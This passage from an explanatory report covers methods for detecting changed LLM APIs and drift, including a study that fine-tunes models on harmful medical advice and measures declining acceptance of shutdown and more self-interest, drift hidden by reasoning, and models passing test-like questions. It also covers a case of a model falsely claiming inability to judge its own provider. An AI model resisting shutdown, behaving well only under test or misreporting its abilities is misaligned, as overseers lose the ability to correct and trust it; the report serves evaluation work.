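The researchers built a benchmark, TinyChange, with 58 slightly altered versions of each of five models, made by fine-tuning, removing parameters or adding random noise. They measured detection with the ROC AUC, the chance that a changed model gets a higher value of *S* than an unchanged one, so guessing scores 0.5. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, the MMD test 0.670, and a comparison of accuracy on 100 algebra questions 0.878. Tracking often detected a single step of fine-tuning. Each tracking test used 28 input tokens and 20 output tokens, while an MMD test used about 29,000 and 20,000.

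However, only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore designed a method that needs only the output token. It works at temperature zero, where the model should always choose its most likely token. Most prompts then give the same token every time, even after a small change to the model. But for some prompts, called border inputs, two or more tokens are tied for most likely. Tiny fluctuations on the server then determine which one is chosen, so repeated requests give different tokens. Even a slight change to the model can break the tie, after which every request gives the same token.

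These prompts are so sensitive because their signal-to-noise ratio, which determines how easily a test can detect a small change, grows without limit as the temperature falls. For two competing tokens, the ratio is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)/τ², where *p* is the probability of one of them and τ is the temperature. When the tokens are tied, *p*(1 − *p*) stays at 1/4 as τ falls, so the ratio keeps growing. If one token clearly leads, *p*(1 − *p*) vanishes faster than τ² and the ratio goes to zero.

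To find border inputs, the tester sends short random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The standard version then collects 50 reference replies to each of five border inputs. Every later check collects three more replies to each input and averages the differences from the reference over the five. Using only one prompt would not be enough, because three replies will agree by chance a quarter of the time when two tokens are still evenly tied. All five prompts will do this only about once in 1,000 checks.

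On an extended TinyChange with nine models, the border-input test scored 0.90, and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The MMD test, adapted to temperature zero, scored 0.61 on the same budget and needed $67 to reach 0.88. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how hard they searched.

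| | MMD test | Rank test | Log-probability tracking | Border inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed from the API | Text | Text | Token probabilities | Text at temperature zero |
| Needed for comparison | Earlier replies or a trusted copy | A trusted copy, run locally | Earlier replies | Earlier replies |
| API replies per check | 250, up to 50 tokens each | 100, up to 30 tokens each | 10, one token each | 15, one token each |
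| Changes tried | Quantisation, watermarks, fine-tuning, other models | Quantisation, hidden instructions, fine-tuning, other models | Fine-tuning, removed parameters, noise | Fine-tuning, removed parameters, noise |
| Detection | Median power 77.4% for quantisation and watermarks | Average power 0.39–0.64 at 4 bits, 0.05–0.13 at 8 bits | ROC AUC 0.915 | ROC AUC 0.90 |
| False alarms | Set to 5%; 8–14% on another GPU | Set to 5%; 6–9% on another GPU | Depend on the threshold | Depend on the threshold |

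The detection figures use different scales. TinyChange contains no quantised models, so the high scores of the one-token methods do not show that these methods would detect an 8-bit version of a model. Rounding parameters is, however, a little like adding noise to them.

### What the tests found on commercial services

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at which nine companies served Llama models, for less than a dollar per audit. They accepted a match with either the 32-bit or the 16-bit original, and 11 endpoints matched neither. All of Perplexity's failed. Its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Together AI's endpoints all passed, even though that company was one of only two that disclosed changes affecting their outputs, in its case quantisation. Either the tested endpoints were not the quantised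 ones or the test missed it. (Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, as the paper discloses.)

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reported 37 suspected changes, of which 34 affected open-weight models and none were on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. At a 5% false alarm rate, hourly tests would produce about 438 false alarms per endpoint each year, so the researchers flagged a change only when *S* rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The sequential methods used for accuracy charts would also control false alarms. The researchers could not confirm what had happened. Two of the companies they asked declined to give details, and two did not reply.

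Chauvin and colleagues used the border-input method to check 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog clearly confirms one of these changes. The company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, monitored the same model at several companies and found that its stability differed substantially between them.

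### Noisy servers and missed quantisation

An unchanged model can produce different outputs because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total. Servers process several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch, which varies with traffic, can change that order. *MarginGate* (2026) found that this rarely changes which token is chosen, and that it mostly does so when the top two are nearly tied. But one different token can change the rest of the reply. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model produced 80 different replies, even though the model was supposed to choose the most likely token every time. Different GPUs and serving software add further variation.

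Even accuracy can vary while the model stays the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that one small reasoning model's accuracy on a short mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation of 7 to 13 percentage points, depending on the batch size.

The most thorough criticism of the tests came from Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. They sent 100 requests to several commercial APIs and to their own copies of the same two models, always asking for the most likely token, and the replies never matched exactly. They also noted that the MMD between two genuine copies of a model can be quite large, even with a reputable provider, because the serving software differs, so a tester might wrongly accuse an honest company.

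The same audit found that quantised models often went undetected. For 8-bit versions of smaller models, the MMD test's power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, no better than its false alarm rate. The test worked better on larger models, but its power fell to about 0.05 when only 20% of the replies came from the 8-bit version. Programs trained to recognise a model by its writing style identified quantised versions 48.7% to 51.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

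These results may be compatible with the 77.4% power that Gao and colleagues reported, because that figure is a median that includes watermarks and 4-bit versions. Another difference is that Cai and colleagues used permutations to calculate p-values, whereas Gao and colleagues mostly drew extra samples from the reference model, which can give more power. The low scores for 8-bit models in the rank-test study support the criticism.

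If a test fails to detect that an API has switched to an 8-bit version of a model, the user may not lose much. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits. But the smaller Llama 3 8B fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on a set of mathematics problems, so the loss is not always negligible.

Later methods deal with server noise by measuring it. Log-probability tracking compares averages over repeated requests, and its researchers tested it with prompts mixed into simulated traffic from other users. The border-input method needs the noise, because a perfectly deterministic server would break each tie the same way every time at temperature zero, and the tester would find no border inputs. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compares two runs of the same 16-bit model as a control. Its test reported a difference between them no more often than its false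 alarm rate allowed, but whether it could detect quantisation depended on the prompt and the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) estimates the temperature from the API's replies before checking them against the claimed model, so a changed temperature setting should not be mistaken for a different model.

Karvonen and colleagues removed most of the randomness from the test. If the provider shares its random seed, which determines every random choice, the tester can replay a reply on a trusted copy. More than 98% of tokens then match, and the method scores each mismatch by how far the copy's own token outscored the provider's. It distinguished 4-bit models almost perfectly within 300 tokens. To avoid accusing honest providers, the team also measured how much replies diverged across GPUs and set-ups they considered acceptable.

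This tolerance can hide real changes. For one Qwen model, the acceptable range was so wide that the standard score missed a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. Other serving software running the same model diverged about as much as a version with its working memory compressed to 8 bits, and the researchers excluded that software from the acceptable range. They concluded that users have to decide which differences between implementations matter. No statistical test can decide this, because "the same model" might mean the same parameters or the same behaviour to the last token.

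### What a positive result means

Unless it is a false alarm, a positive result means that something in the served system differs. The provider might have changed the parameters, the hidden instructions, the hardware, the sampling settings or the code that tidies up the text. In one live test by Zhu and colleagues, the MMD test reported a difference between Hugging Face's Mistral model and the original in every run. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each reply. Once the researchers put it back, the test reported a difference in only 21% of runs.

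The size of the difference is a poor guide to its importance. When Gao and colleagues compared providers on programming problems, differences in MMD accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps. Some pairs of providers had a large MMD although both solved fewer than 10% of the problems, because one returned faulty code and the other returned nonsense. A single step of fine-tuning can trigger the one-token tests, though users would probably never notice the change. But changes that don't affect the model's parameters can be serious. Chauvin and colleagues note that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 degraded Claude's replies for weeks, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

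In the invented example, an MMD test on replies to the 400 questions could detect the change whether it came from refusals or errors. It could also give the same result if the only change were a greeting at the start of each answer. The tests that send "x" or a random token might find nothing. If the provider had tightened a classifier that blocks certain biology questions, as Fable 5's do, a single letter would not trigger it and the reply would stay the same.

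*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the MMD test on unofficial resellers of OpenAI's and other companies' models, warns that finding no difference on one set of prompts does not certify the service. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin argues that small changes are acceptable if providers disclose them, so that users can check whether their own tasks still work. If providers don't disclose changes, a tester can at least run a cheap hourly test and ask the 400 questions again when it raises an alarm.

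## Ruling out noise, changed settings and changed expectations

A score can fall even if the model has not changed. The drop may be due to chance, the tester may have used different settings, or the company may have altered the product around the model. If the evidence consists of complaints, the people complaining may have become harder to please.

Chance alone can produce large differences between runs. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, gave an open model the same 27 mathematics problems twice. It solved 19 the first time and 15 the second, although nothing about it had changed. That study tested whether cheaper ways of running a model make its answers worse. A month later, in October 2026, Kaplan adapted the method to drift.

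### How much an unchanged model varies

The drift study used questions called stems, each written to reveal a particular tendency, such as whether the model would accept being shut down. Each stem had six paraphrases so that the result did not depend on one wording. Thirty stems tested self-interest, which the study measured by whether the model declined offers of more resources, access or autonomy than its task needed. Another 30 tested whether it accepted being stopped or modified. A third set contained 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, without paraphrases. The right response to these was to refuse. A judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled each reply as aligned or not.

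To create drift of a known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions. Some versions were trained only on correct answers. For the others, between 1% and 100% of the training answers contained subtly harmful advice. Kaplan compared the harmful versions with the correct-advice version rather than the original model, because fine-tuning on harmless data can also change behaviour. The correct-advice version of Llama refused harmful requests 19 percentage points less often than the original did.

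The comparison is paired, which means that it sets each reply beside the other version's reply to the same question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains the advantage. Some questions are hard for both versions, and pairing removes this shared variation. If *d* is the change in score on one question and *n* is the number of questions, the standard error of the average change is

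SE = √(Var(*d*) / *n*)

Suppose the model in the invented example lost 90 correct answers and gained 23. The standard error of the change is then 2.5 percentage points, or 3.3 if the tester compares only the two totals. The fall from 304 to 237 is 16.75 points, more than six times the 2.5-point standard error.

This formula assumes that the questions are independent, but paraphrases of the same stem are not. A model that misreads a stem in one wording may well misread it in all six. Kaplan therefore drew 30 stems at random from the original 30, allowing repeats and keeping each stem's paraphrases together, and recalculated the drift. Kaplan repeated this 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. Correlation among the paraphrases tripled the variance of some comparisons. Miller found a larger effect on a reading test with many questions about each passage,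 where the correct standard error was three times the naive one, making the variance nine times as large.

The null test checks whether the method finds differences where none exist. Every version answered every question twice, so the true difference between the two sets of answers was zero. Across 40 versions and settings, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points on self-interest, and the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. The interval excluded zero in one case for accepting oversight and in none for harmful requests.

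Kaplan's earlier study added a second kind of null test, which sped up the model using a method that provably leaves the distribution of its answers unchanged. Any measured difference would therefore point to a fault in the experiment. During development, the test exposed two faults that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality.

Suppose the tester in the invented example had also repeated the 400 questions before the change, and the model had got 300 right instead of 304, losing 22 correct answers and gaining 18. That one-point fall has a standard error of 1.6 points, so it is consistent with no change.

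Little of this noise comes from the judge. When it labelled 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. The judge accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability in the comparisons, and the models' own randomness accounted for at least 73%. Kaplan found a similar share, 8% to 12%, for a judge that graded quality on a seven-point scale. Adding questions therefore improves precision much more than improving the judge would.

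Kaplan argues that a consistent judge's errors cancel if they are the same before and after the change. This holds for an unchanged model, but not entirely for one that has drifted. The judge of medical answers recognised only 77% of the answers known to be harmful, so it understated how much harmful advice the altered models gave.

### The smallest change a test can detect

The minimum detectable change is the smallest true change that a test would detect 80% of the time. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, it equals 2.8 standard errors. Such a test detects a change when the measured difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true change were exactly that large, the measured difference would fall short half the time, so the true change must be another 0.84 standard errors larger for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

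From the null test in the invented example, the minimum detectable change is 4.4 points, or about 18 questions out of 400. Kaplan's tests varied widely in what they could detect:

| Model | Typical aligned rate on self-interest | Self-interest | Accepting oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 95% | 2.5–3.2 points | 5.2–5.7 points | 11–15 points |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 85% | 6.5–8.0 points | 8.6–8.7 points | 22–23 points |
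| Llama | 63% | 8.3–10.8 points | 7.6–11.3 points | 20–21 points |

The self-interest questions were the same in every row, but the precision differs because a yes-or-no answer has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. The variance is 0.05 for a model that gives the aligned answer 95% of the time and 0.23 for one that gives it 63% of the time. This difference alone roughly doubles the standard error. Answers to the paraphrases were also more strongly correlated for Llama and for Qwen without reasoning, which explains most of the remaining gap.

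The harmful requests gave the least precise results because there were few of them. Each version gave 70 replies to them (35 requests, asked twice), compared with 360 replies on self-interest. With reasoning on, the original Qwen refused 87% of the harmful requests and the correct-advice version refused about 79%. That drop might matter a lot to a company, but this test could not distinguish it from noise. Someone who mainly wants to track refusals would need many more requests.

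The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of question stems, so halving the minimum detectable change takes four times as many stems. To detect a change of 5 points in the noisier models, Kaplan would have needed between 50 and 140 stems instead of 30. Rare behaviour requires even larger samples. Distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

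Asking each question several times also helps, up to a point. In Miller's example of a 198-question test, asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the minimum detectable change from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repeats would help little, because they average out the model's randomness but not the differences between questions.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. At temperature zero, a true-or-false question that the model gets right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and one at 40% becomes one it always gets wrong. The answers to each question no longer vary, but scores differ more between questions, which in Miller's example triples the smallest variance the tester can reach. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score.

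A high starting rate makes small falls easy to detect but leaves no room for improvement. Kaplan also tried a judge that graded replies from 1 to 7, hoping it would detect partial changes. With reasoning on, 97% of the correct-advice model's replies already scored 7, so the finer scale added little. Kaplan recommends writing questions that the model doesn't already answer almost perfectly, although the results will be noisier.

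A total score can also hide a change that affects only some questions. In a preliminary run across seven tendencies, the fully harmful version's overall aligned rate fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but its rate for self-interest fell by about 18. The largest of seven changes is sometimes large by chance, so Kaplan wrote new self-interest stems and measured again. This time the fall was 12 points. A tester who wants to report every subset can instead correct for the number of comparisons, which *evalci* (2026), a free software library, does automatically.

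### When a test finds nothing

"No significant change" can mean that the model is the same or that the test was too weak. An equivalence bound separates the two. It is the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. (The interval is 90% because the tester checks each side separately at the 5% level.)

Two of Kaplan's results on self-interest show the difference. Neither is statistically significant. With reasoning on, the version trained on 75% harmful answers differed from the correct-advice version by −1.2 points (interval −2.9 to +0.9), so a large drift is unlikely under those conditions. With reasoning off, the version trained on 25% harmful answers differed by −4.7 points (interval −9.2 to +0.3), which is compatible with a drift of 9 points.

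These intervals do not include every source of variation. Kaplan measured the original Qwen on two rented servers, and the second reading was 2.8 points lower. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. The difference nearly vanished after Kaplan excluded replies that were based on a misreading of the question and took no position. Users of a commercial API cannot choose the server, but they can repeat the null test on different days to see how much the server affects the results.

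### The same model with reasoning on and off

Qwen3.5-9B can reason step by step before it answers, and the user can switch this off. Kaplan tested the same fine-tuned versions with reasoning on and off. The first two rows below show the change in the aligned rate on self-interest, in percentage points, relative to the correct-advice version. The other two show how often the models gave harmful answers to medical questions not seen in training.

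| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Self-interest, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

At 75%, the harmful training seemed to have no effect until Kaplan switched the reasoning off. The model then gave the aligned answer 30.4 percentage points less often than the correct-advice version did. The model's internal activity supported the result with reasoning off, since a measure associated with power-seeking had already moved 71% of the way to its level in the fully harmful version.

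A setting can therefore hide drift, and changing it can produce what looks like drift. If a company ran the 75% version with reasoning on and later switched reasoning off to save money, the share of aligned answers on self-interest would fall from about 95% to about 57% without any change to the model's parameters.

Very little reasoning is enough to hide most of the effect. In a separate experiment, the 75% version drifted by 21 points with no reasoning and by 5 points with 256 tokens of reasoning, a limit that usually cut the model off before it had finished. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots or one repeated sentence also seemed to hide some of the drift, though less than real reasoning did, and this result is less certain.

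Kaplan offers several explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also allow the original safety training to take effect. Reasoning pushes every version towards a perfect score, which explains part of the result but not a gap of 30 points. The reasoning was aligned about as often as the answers, so Kaplan found little sign that the model was planning misbehaviour and then concealing it.

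The limit on reply length can also distort the results. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen often used up all 8,000 tokens before answering. The correct-advice version did so at least once on 30% of the questions, while the original model almost never did. Kaplan discarded the unfinished replies and asked again. This may have hidden some of the drift, because the longest reasoning seemed to show more of it. A tester who counted unfinished replies as wrong answers would see accuracy fall, even though the model had neither refused nor made a mistake.

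This evidence comes from one single-author preprint, and the contrast between reasoning on and off comes from one 9-billion-parameter model. Kaplan induced the drift deliberately, mostly with one training run for each share of harmful answers, and did not test closed models or providers' ordinary updates. The reasoning-on results also compare versions that ran on different servers. The questions looked like test questions, so a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could have passed them. Drift may not stay hidden in the same way in larger models. Even so, a tester loses little by recording the reasoning setting and testing with reasoning both on and off.

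### The product around the model

Most people use a model through a product that adds its own instructions, chooses settings and decides how much of the conversation the model sees. In early 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes to the product. These changes also affected two related products, but not the API.

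| Change | Started | Ended | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, Claude was much faster at medium effort and only slightly less capable. Users could switch back to high effort, but most kept the default. The models' capability had therefore not fallen, although many users got worse results.

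The bug came from a change meant to make idle sessions quicker and cheaper for users to resume. If a user left a session idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, before the session resumed. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had done things, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. The extra processing probably also made customers reach their usage limits faster.

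The third change was an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without finding any loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

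The company began investigating the reports in early March but could not at first tell them from normal variation in user feedback. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Neither the company's tests nor its employees' own use initially reproduced the problems. Many employees were not using exactly the public version, and two unrelated experiments hid the bug from the engineers, who needed more than a week to find the cause even once they were looking for it.

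An outside tester would have had similar trouble. If Anthropic's account is right, sending the 400 questions directly to the API would have shown no change at any point. Asking them in Claude Code, each in a new session, might have revealed the lower effort but not the bug, which appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. A three-point loss from the length instruction would have meant about 12 fewer correct answers, and the smallest drop the test could reliably detect was 18.

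This is the company's own account, and outsiders can't fully verify it. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* relies on the same post, but adds that infrastructure faults at Anthropic caused earlier complaints about Claude. Willison (2026), a software developer, concluded that the Claude Code complaints were justified even though the models were not the cause.

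### Users who have become harder to please

Complaints can also increase when neither the model nor the product has changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two models and votes for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

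The researchers selected 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, in which both models were fixed versions. They compared each pair of models only with itself over time and found that the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

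Their explanation starts from a simple model of a vote. Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the quality of the two answers as the voter sees it, and let *r* be the lowest quality that the voter will accept. The voter rejects both answers when

max(*q*₁, *q*₂) < *r*

More rejections could mean that *r* has risen, that voters now notice more flaws, or that the answers have become worse. In 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, but when voters chose one answer, they picked the stronger model about as often in August as in January. If they had stopped paying attention, they would have picked it less often.

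Harder prompts do not seem to explain the trend. It was 1.57 points a month after the researchers adjusted for the prompts' language, subject, difficulty and length, and 1.30 on easy English prompts alone. Refusals do not seem to explain it either, since it was 1.60 after the researchers excluded votes in which the site's records flagged a refusal. Hidden changes in how companies ran the models are a less likely cause, because the trend also appeared for models with published parameters and for models whose answers stayed about the same length. Changes to the website's design also did not account for it.

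The same voters became stricter over time, by 1.90 points a month, so the trend does not come only from new people joining. People who joined later were also more likely to reject both answers in their first recorded vote, possibly because using better models elsewhere had raised their expectations. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make a voter stricter in the next, which suggests that standards rise gradually.

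Over the same period, the models on the site improved enough that an average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average model from May 2023. Yet the share of all votes that were "both are bad" went from 19.4% to 20.6%.

The study does not prove that better models caused the higher standards, because model quality rose almost in a straight line with time and anything else that grew steadily would fit equally well. The records contain no text, so the researchers could not check whether people judged identical answers more harshly over time. Their closest check used a group of frequently repeated prompts, where the trend was 1.61 points but too uncertain to rule out zero. They identified voters by network address, which several people can share, and the data end in August 2024.

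The main lesson for monitoring a model is to keep some of the things that people rate fixed. Without a fixed reference, 17 of the 18 unchanged models with the most votes would have appeared to get worse. For each model, Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated the monthly change from pairs that did not include it and subtracted that change from the model's results. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Saved answers would be a better reference, because they also keep the prompt the same.

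### The order of the checks

The cheapest checks should come first, and there is no point in looking for the cause of a fall that may be noise. For the fall from 304 to 237, a sensible order would be:

1. Score the saved replies from both runs again with the same judge and the same answer key. This needs no new requests, and it catches a judge that has changed or a program that no longer recognises correct answers. If people rate the replies, mix old and new ones together and hide the dates.
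2. Ask the current service all 400 questions twice, ideally on different days. Use this null test to calculate the minimum detectable change. If the fall is smaller than that, add questions before going further, and report how large a change the test could have missed.
3. Compare the settings of the two runs, including the model version, reasoning effort, length limit, temperature and any standing instructions. Restore the old settings and ask again.
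4. If the questions went through a product, send them directly to the API as well. If only the product's score has fallen, look for the cause there. When users complain about long or interrupted sessions, reproduce one, because single questions will not show the fault.
5. Run the questions with reasoning on and with it off, if the service allows both. A gap between the two is evidence of drift only if it has grown since an earlier test, so the tester should record both scores from the start.

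An API identity test can then give separate evidence that the served system has changed. If the fall remains, the next step is to read the 163 replies that earned no mark.

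## Sorting refusals from failed attempts

Seven labels cover almost everything a model can send back: right attempt, wrong attempt, open refusal, claimed inability, partial or evasive answer, clarifying question, and empty or cut-off output. The tester should label the replies from both runs, because the first run contains refusals too. For each reply, the tester can ask these questions in order:

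1. Did a complete reply arrive? A block by a safety filter is an open refusal, and the tester should note that it came from the service. If the reply is empty, failed with a server error or stopped at the length limit, ask the question again, with a higher limit if necessary.
2. Does the reply contain an answer that the key could mark? If so, it is an attempt, right or wrong, even if it also contains words of refusal.
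3. Does it ask for more information? Then it is a clarifying question.
4. Does it decline the task? Label it a claimed inability if the reason is that the model cannot do the task, and an open refusal if it gives any other reason or none.
5. Any other reply is partial or evasive. It discusses the subject without committing to an answer.

A grader looks for an answer before looking for a refusal because many replies contain both. For example, "I can't verify this, but the answer is probably C" counts as an attempt. If a reply answers an easier question with no mention of the change, it is not an attempt at the original one.

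A cut-off reply can look evasive, so the tester should rerun it with a higher token limit. *BioRefusalAudit Interactive Explorer* reports a small test of 75 biology prompts in which 14 replies changed label when the limit rose from 80 tokens to 200. The model may also ask a clarifying question because the prompt is ambiguous, in which case the tester should drop the prompt from both runs.

Suppose that the 400 questions in the invented example produced these labels:

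| Label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right attempt | 304 | 237 |
| Wrong attempt | 76 | 63 |
| Open refusal | 12 | 71 |
| Claimed inability | 5 | 20 |
| Partial or evasive answer | 2 | 6 |
| Clarifying question | 1 | 3 |

Four replies in the second run were cut off. The tester asked those questions again, and the model attempted all four and got them wrong. The questions were complete, so the tester counted evasive answers and clarifying questions as refusals. By this count, the model declined 20 questions before the change and 100 after it. The attempt rate fell from 95% to 75%, while accuracy on attempts fell only from 80% to 79%.

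### "Cannot" and "should not"

The separate label for claimed inability follows a distinction in *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024). Earlier work had mostly catalogued requests that a model should not fulfil, for reasons such as the law, privacy, dangerous information or the developer's instructions. The paper's 16-category taxonomy added requests that a model cannot fulfil, because it lacks a skill or a channel (such as the means to produce images), the request makes no sense, or necessary information is missing.

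The researchers collected 8,650 refusals from public datasets used to train chatbots. One person labelled each, starting from a suggestion by GPT-4o. Four people then labelled 501 of the refusals again without seeing any earlier labels. All four chose the same single category for only 27% of these, and for 10.2% they used at least four different categories between them. The researchers had deliberately chosen varied and unusual examples, so ordinary refusals may be easier to label. But many replies gave no reason for refusing, so the labellers had to guess it from the request.

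Some refusals also belong in both categories. If a user asks a text-only model for a pornographic image, the model cannot make the image and should not make it either. A label that recorded only "cannot" would omit the second reason, which would still apply if an update added image generation.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, label each reply in three layers. The first records whether the reply fulfils the request fully, partly or not at all. If it does not, the second records the reason given: inability, the provider's policy, ethics or none. The third records how the reply declines, such as by refusing openly, apologising or offering an alternative. Because the layers are separate, a change in the model's tone need not appear as a change in its reasons.

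The researchers sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models. Safety filters blocked 2% of the requests, and for another 77% the model replied without doing what the user had asked. In 70% of those replies the model gave an ethical reason, in 23% it gave no reason, in 6% it cited policy and in only 1% it claimed inability. The last figure is low partly because every request was harmful, so it is weak evidence of how often models claim inability when they refuse ordinary exam questions.

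The two taxonomies count slightly different things. Von Recum and colleagues left out ethics as a category because it overlapped too much with the others, but it was the most common reason for refusal in the later study by Li and colleagues. Von Recum and colleagues also treated replies that fail to do the task without openly declining as failures rather than refusals. Li and colleagues included such implicit refusals, which made up about 10% of the refusals they analysed. Two published refusal rates can therefore differ simply because the studies define refusal differently.

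### How far to trust a stated reason

A model's claim that it cannot do a task may be false, so the claim alone does not show that the model has lost a capability. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* examines one 86-turn conversation, held in Korean in December 2025, between its author, TK Lee, and an unnamed commercial model. The model analysed South Korea's market for AI hiring tools in detail, including regulation and competitors. When Lee asked it to judge its own provider, it replied that it could not do so without internal documents, although it had assessed other companies without them.

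Lee called this pattern "learned incapacity", by analogy with learned helplessness in psychology. In learned helplessness, people or animals exposed to harm they could not control stop trying even when they could succeed. Lee labelled each turn as normal performance, refusal or commentary by the model on its own role. Most of the first 30 or so turns were normal performance, and refusals and commentary became more common as the questions turned to the provider.

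Lee considered three simpler explanations:

- A keyword filter might have reacted to the provider's name, but the model also refused paraphrases and indirect questions.
- The model might have lacked the information, but it speculated freely about other companies without inside knowledge.
- The provider might have trained the model to be cautious about legal liability. Lee accepted that this was compatible with the evidence.

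This conversation shows that a model can cite missing documents as an obstacle in one case and ignore the same obstacle in another, which is a reason not to take every claimed inability at face value. As Lee acknowledges, a single conversation cannot show how common this behaviour is or what causes it.

The evidence that the model could have done the task is also weak. Judging a provider's unpublished rules requires different information from judging a market from public knowledge. Lee chose material that contained the pattern and pressed the model on its contradictions. The model eventually conceded "an obvious inconsistency", but it may have been agreeing with a persistent user. A cleaner test would ask the same question about several companies, changing only the name and starting a new conversation each time.

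Larger samples also give reason to doubt that a refusal's wording shows its cause. When Li and colleagues turned on reasoning in Qwen3-32B, the share of refusals that gave no reason fell from 18% to 9%, and the share that gave an ethical reason rose from 75% to 83%. The requests and the model's parameters were the same, although the model may not have refused the same requests each time. Wording also differed widely between models, with GPT-4o giving no reason in 92% of its refusals and Claude Opus 4.6 giving an ethical reason in 92% of its own. The wording may therefore reflect how a model was trained to decline more than why it refused a particular request.

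Li and colleagues write that models often announce a refusal and then answer, or announce an answer and then refuse. They give this as their reason for labelling what a reply delivers, not as a measured result. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) counted a milder mismatch in *Refusal Is Not Scored*. In one of their datasets, 36 of the 297 replies they scored as answers began with a disclaimer about being an AI.

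In the second run of the invented example, the model claimed 20 times that it could not answer. The tester should count these replies as refusals and record the reason given. Finding out whether the model could have answered requires further tests.

### Phrase filters, classifiers and judges

Few people can read thousands of replies, so most evaluations use a program to find the refusals. The simplest is a phrase filter. Kashif and colleagues searched for "I cannot", "I can't" and "I'm not able", and also flagged any reply under 50 characters. In their first dataset, which had 360 replies, the filter flagged 67, and 63 of those were real refusals. The other four were long answers with one of the phrases in the middle. Every match at the start of a reply was correct.

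A filter can also miss refusals, which is harder to notice. In a second dataset, the original filter found 71 refusals but missed 20 because they used a curly apostrophe in "can't" and the filter looked for a straight one. The researchers corrected this and searched the remaining replies for other phrasings, but did not check a random sample.

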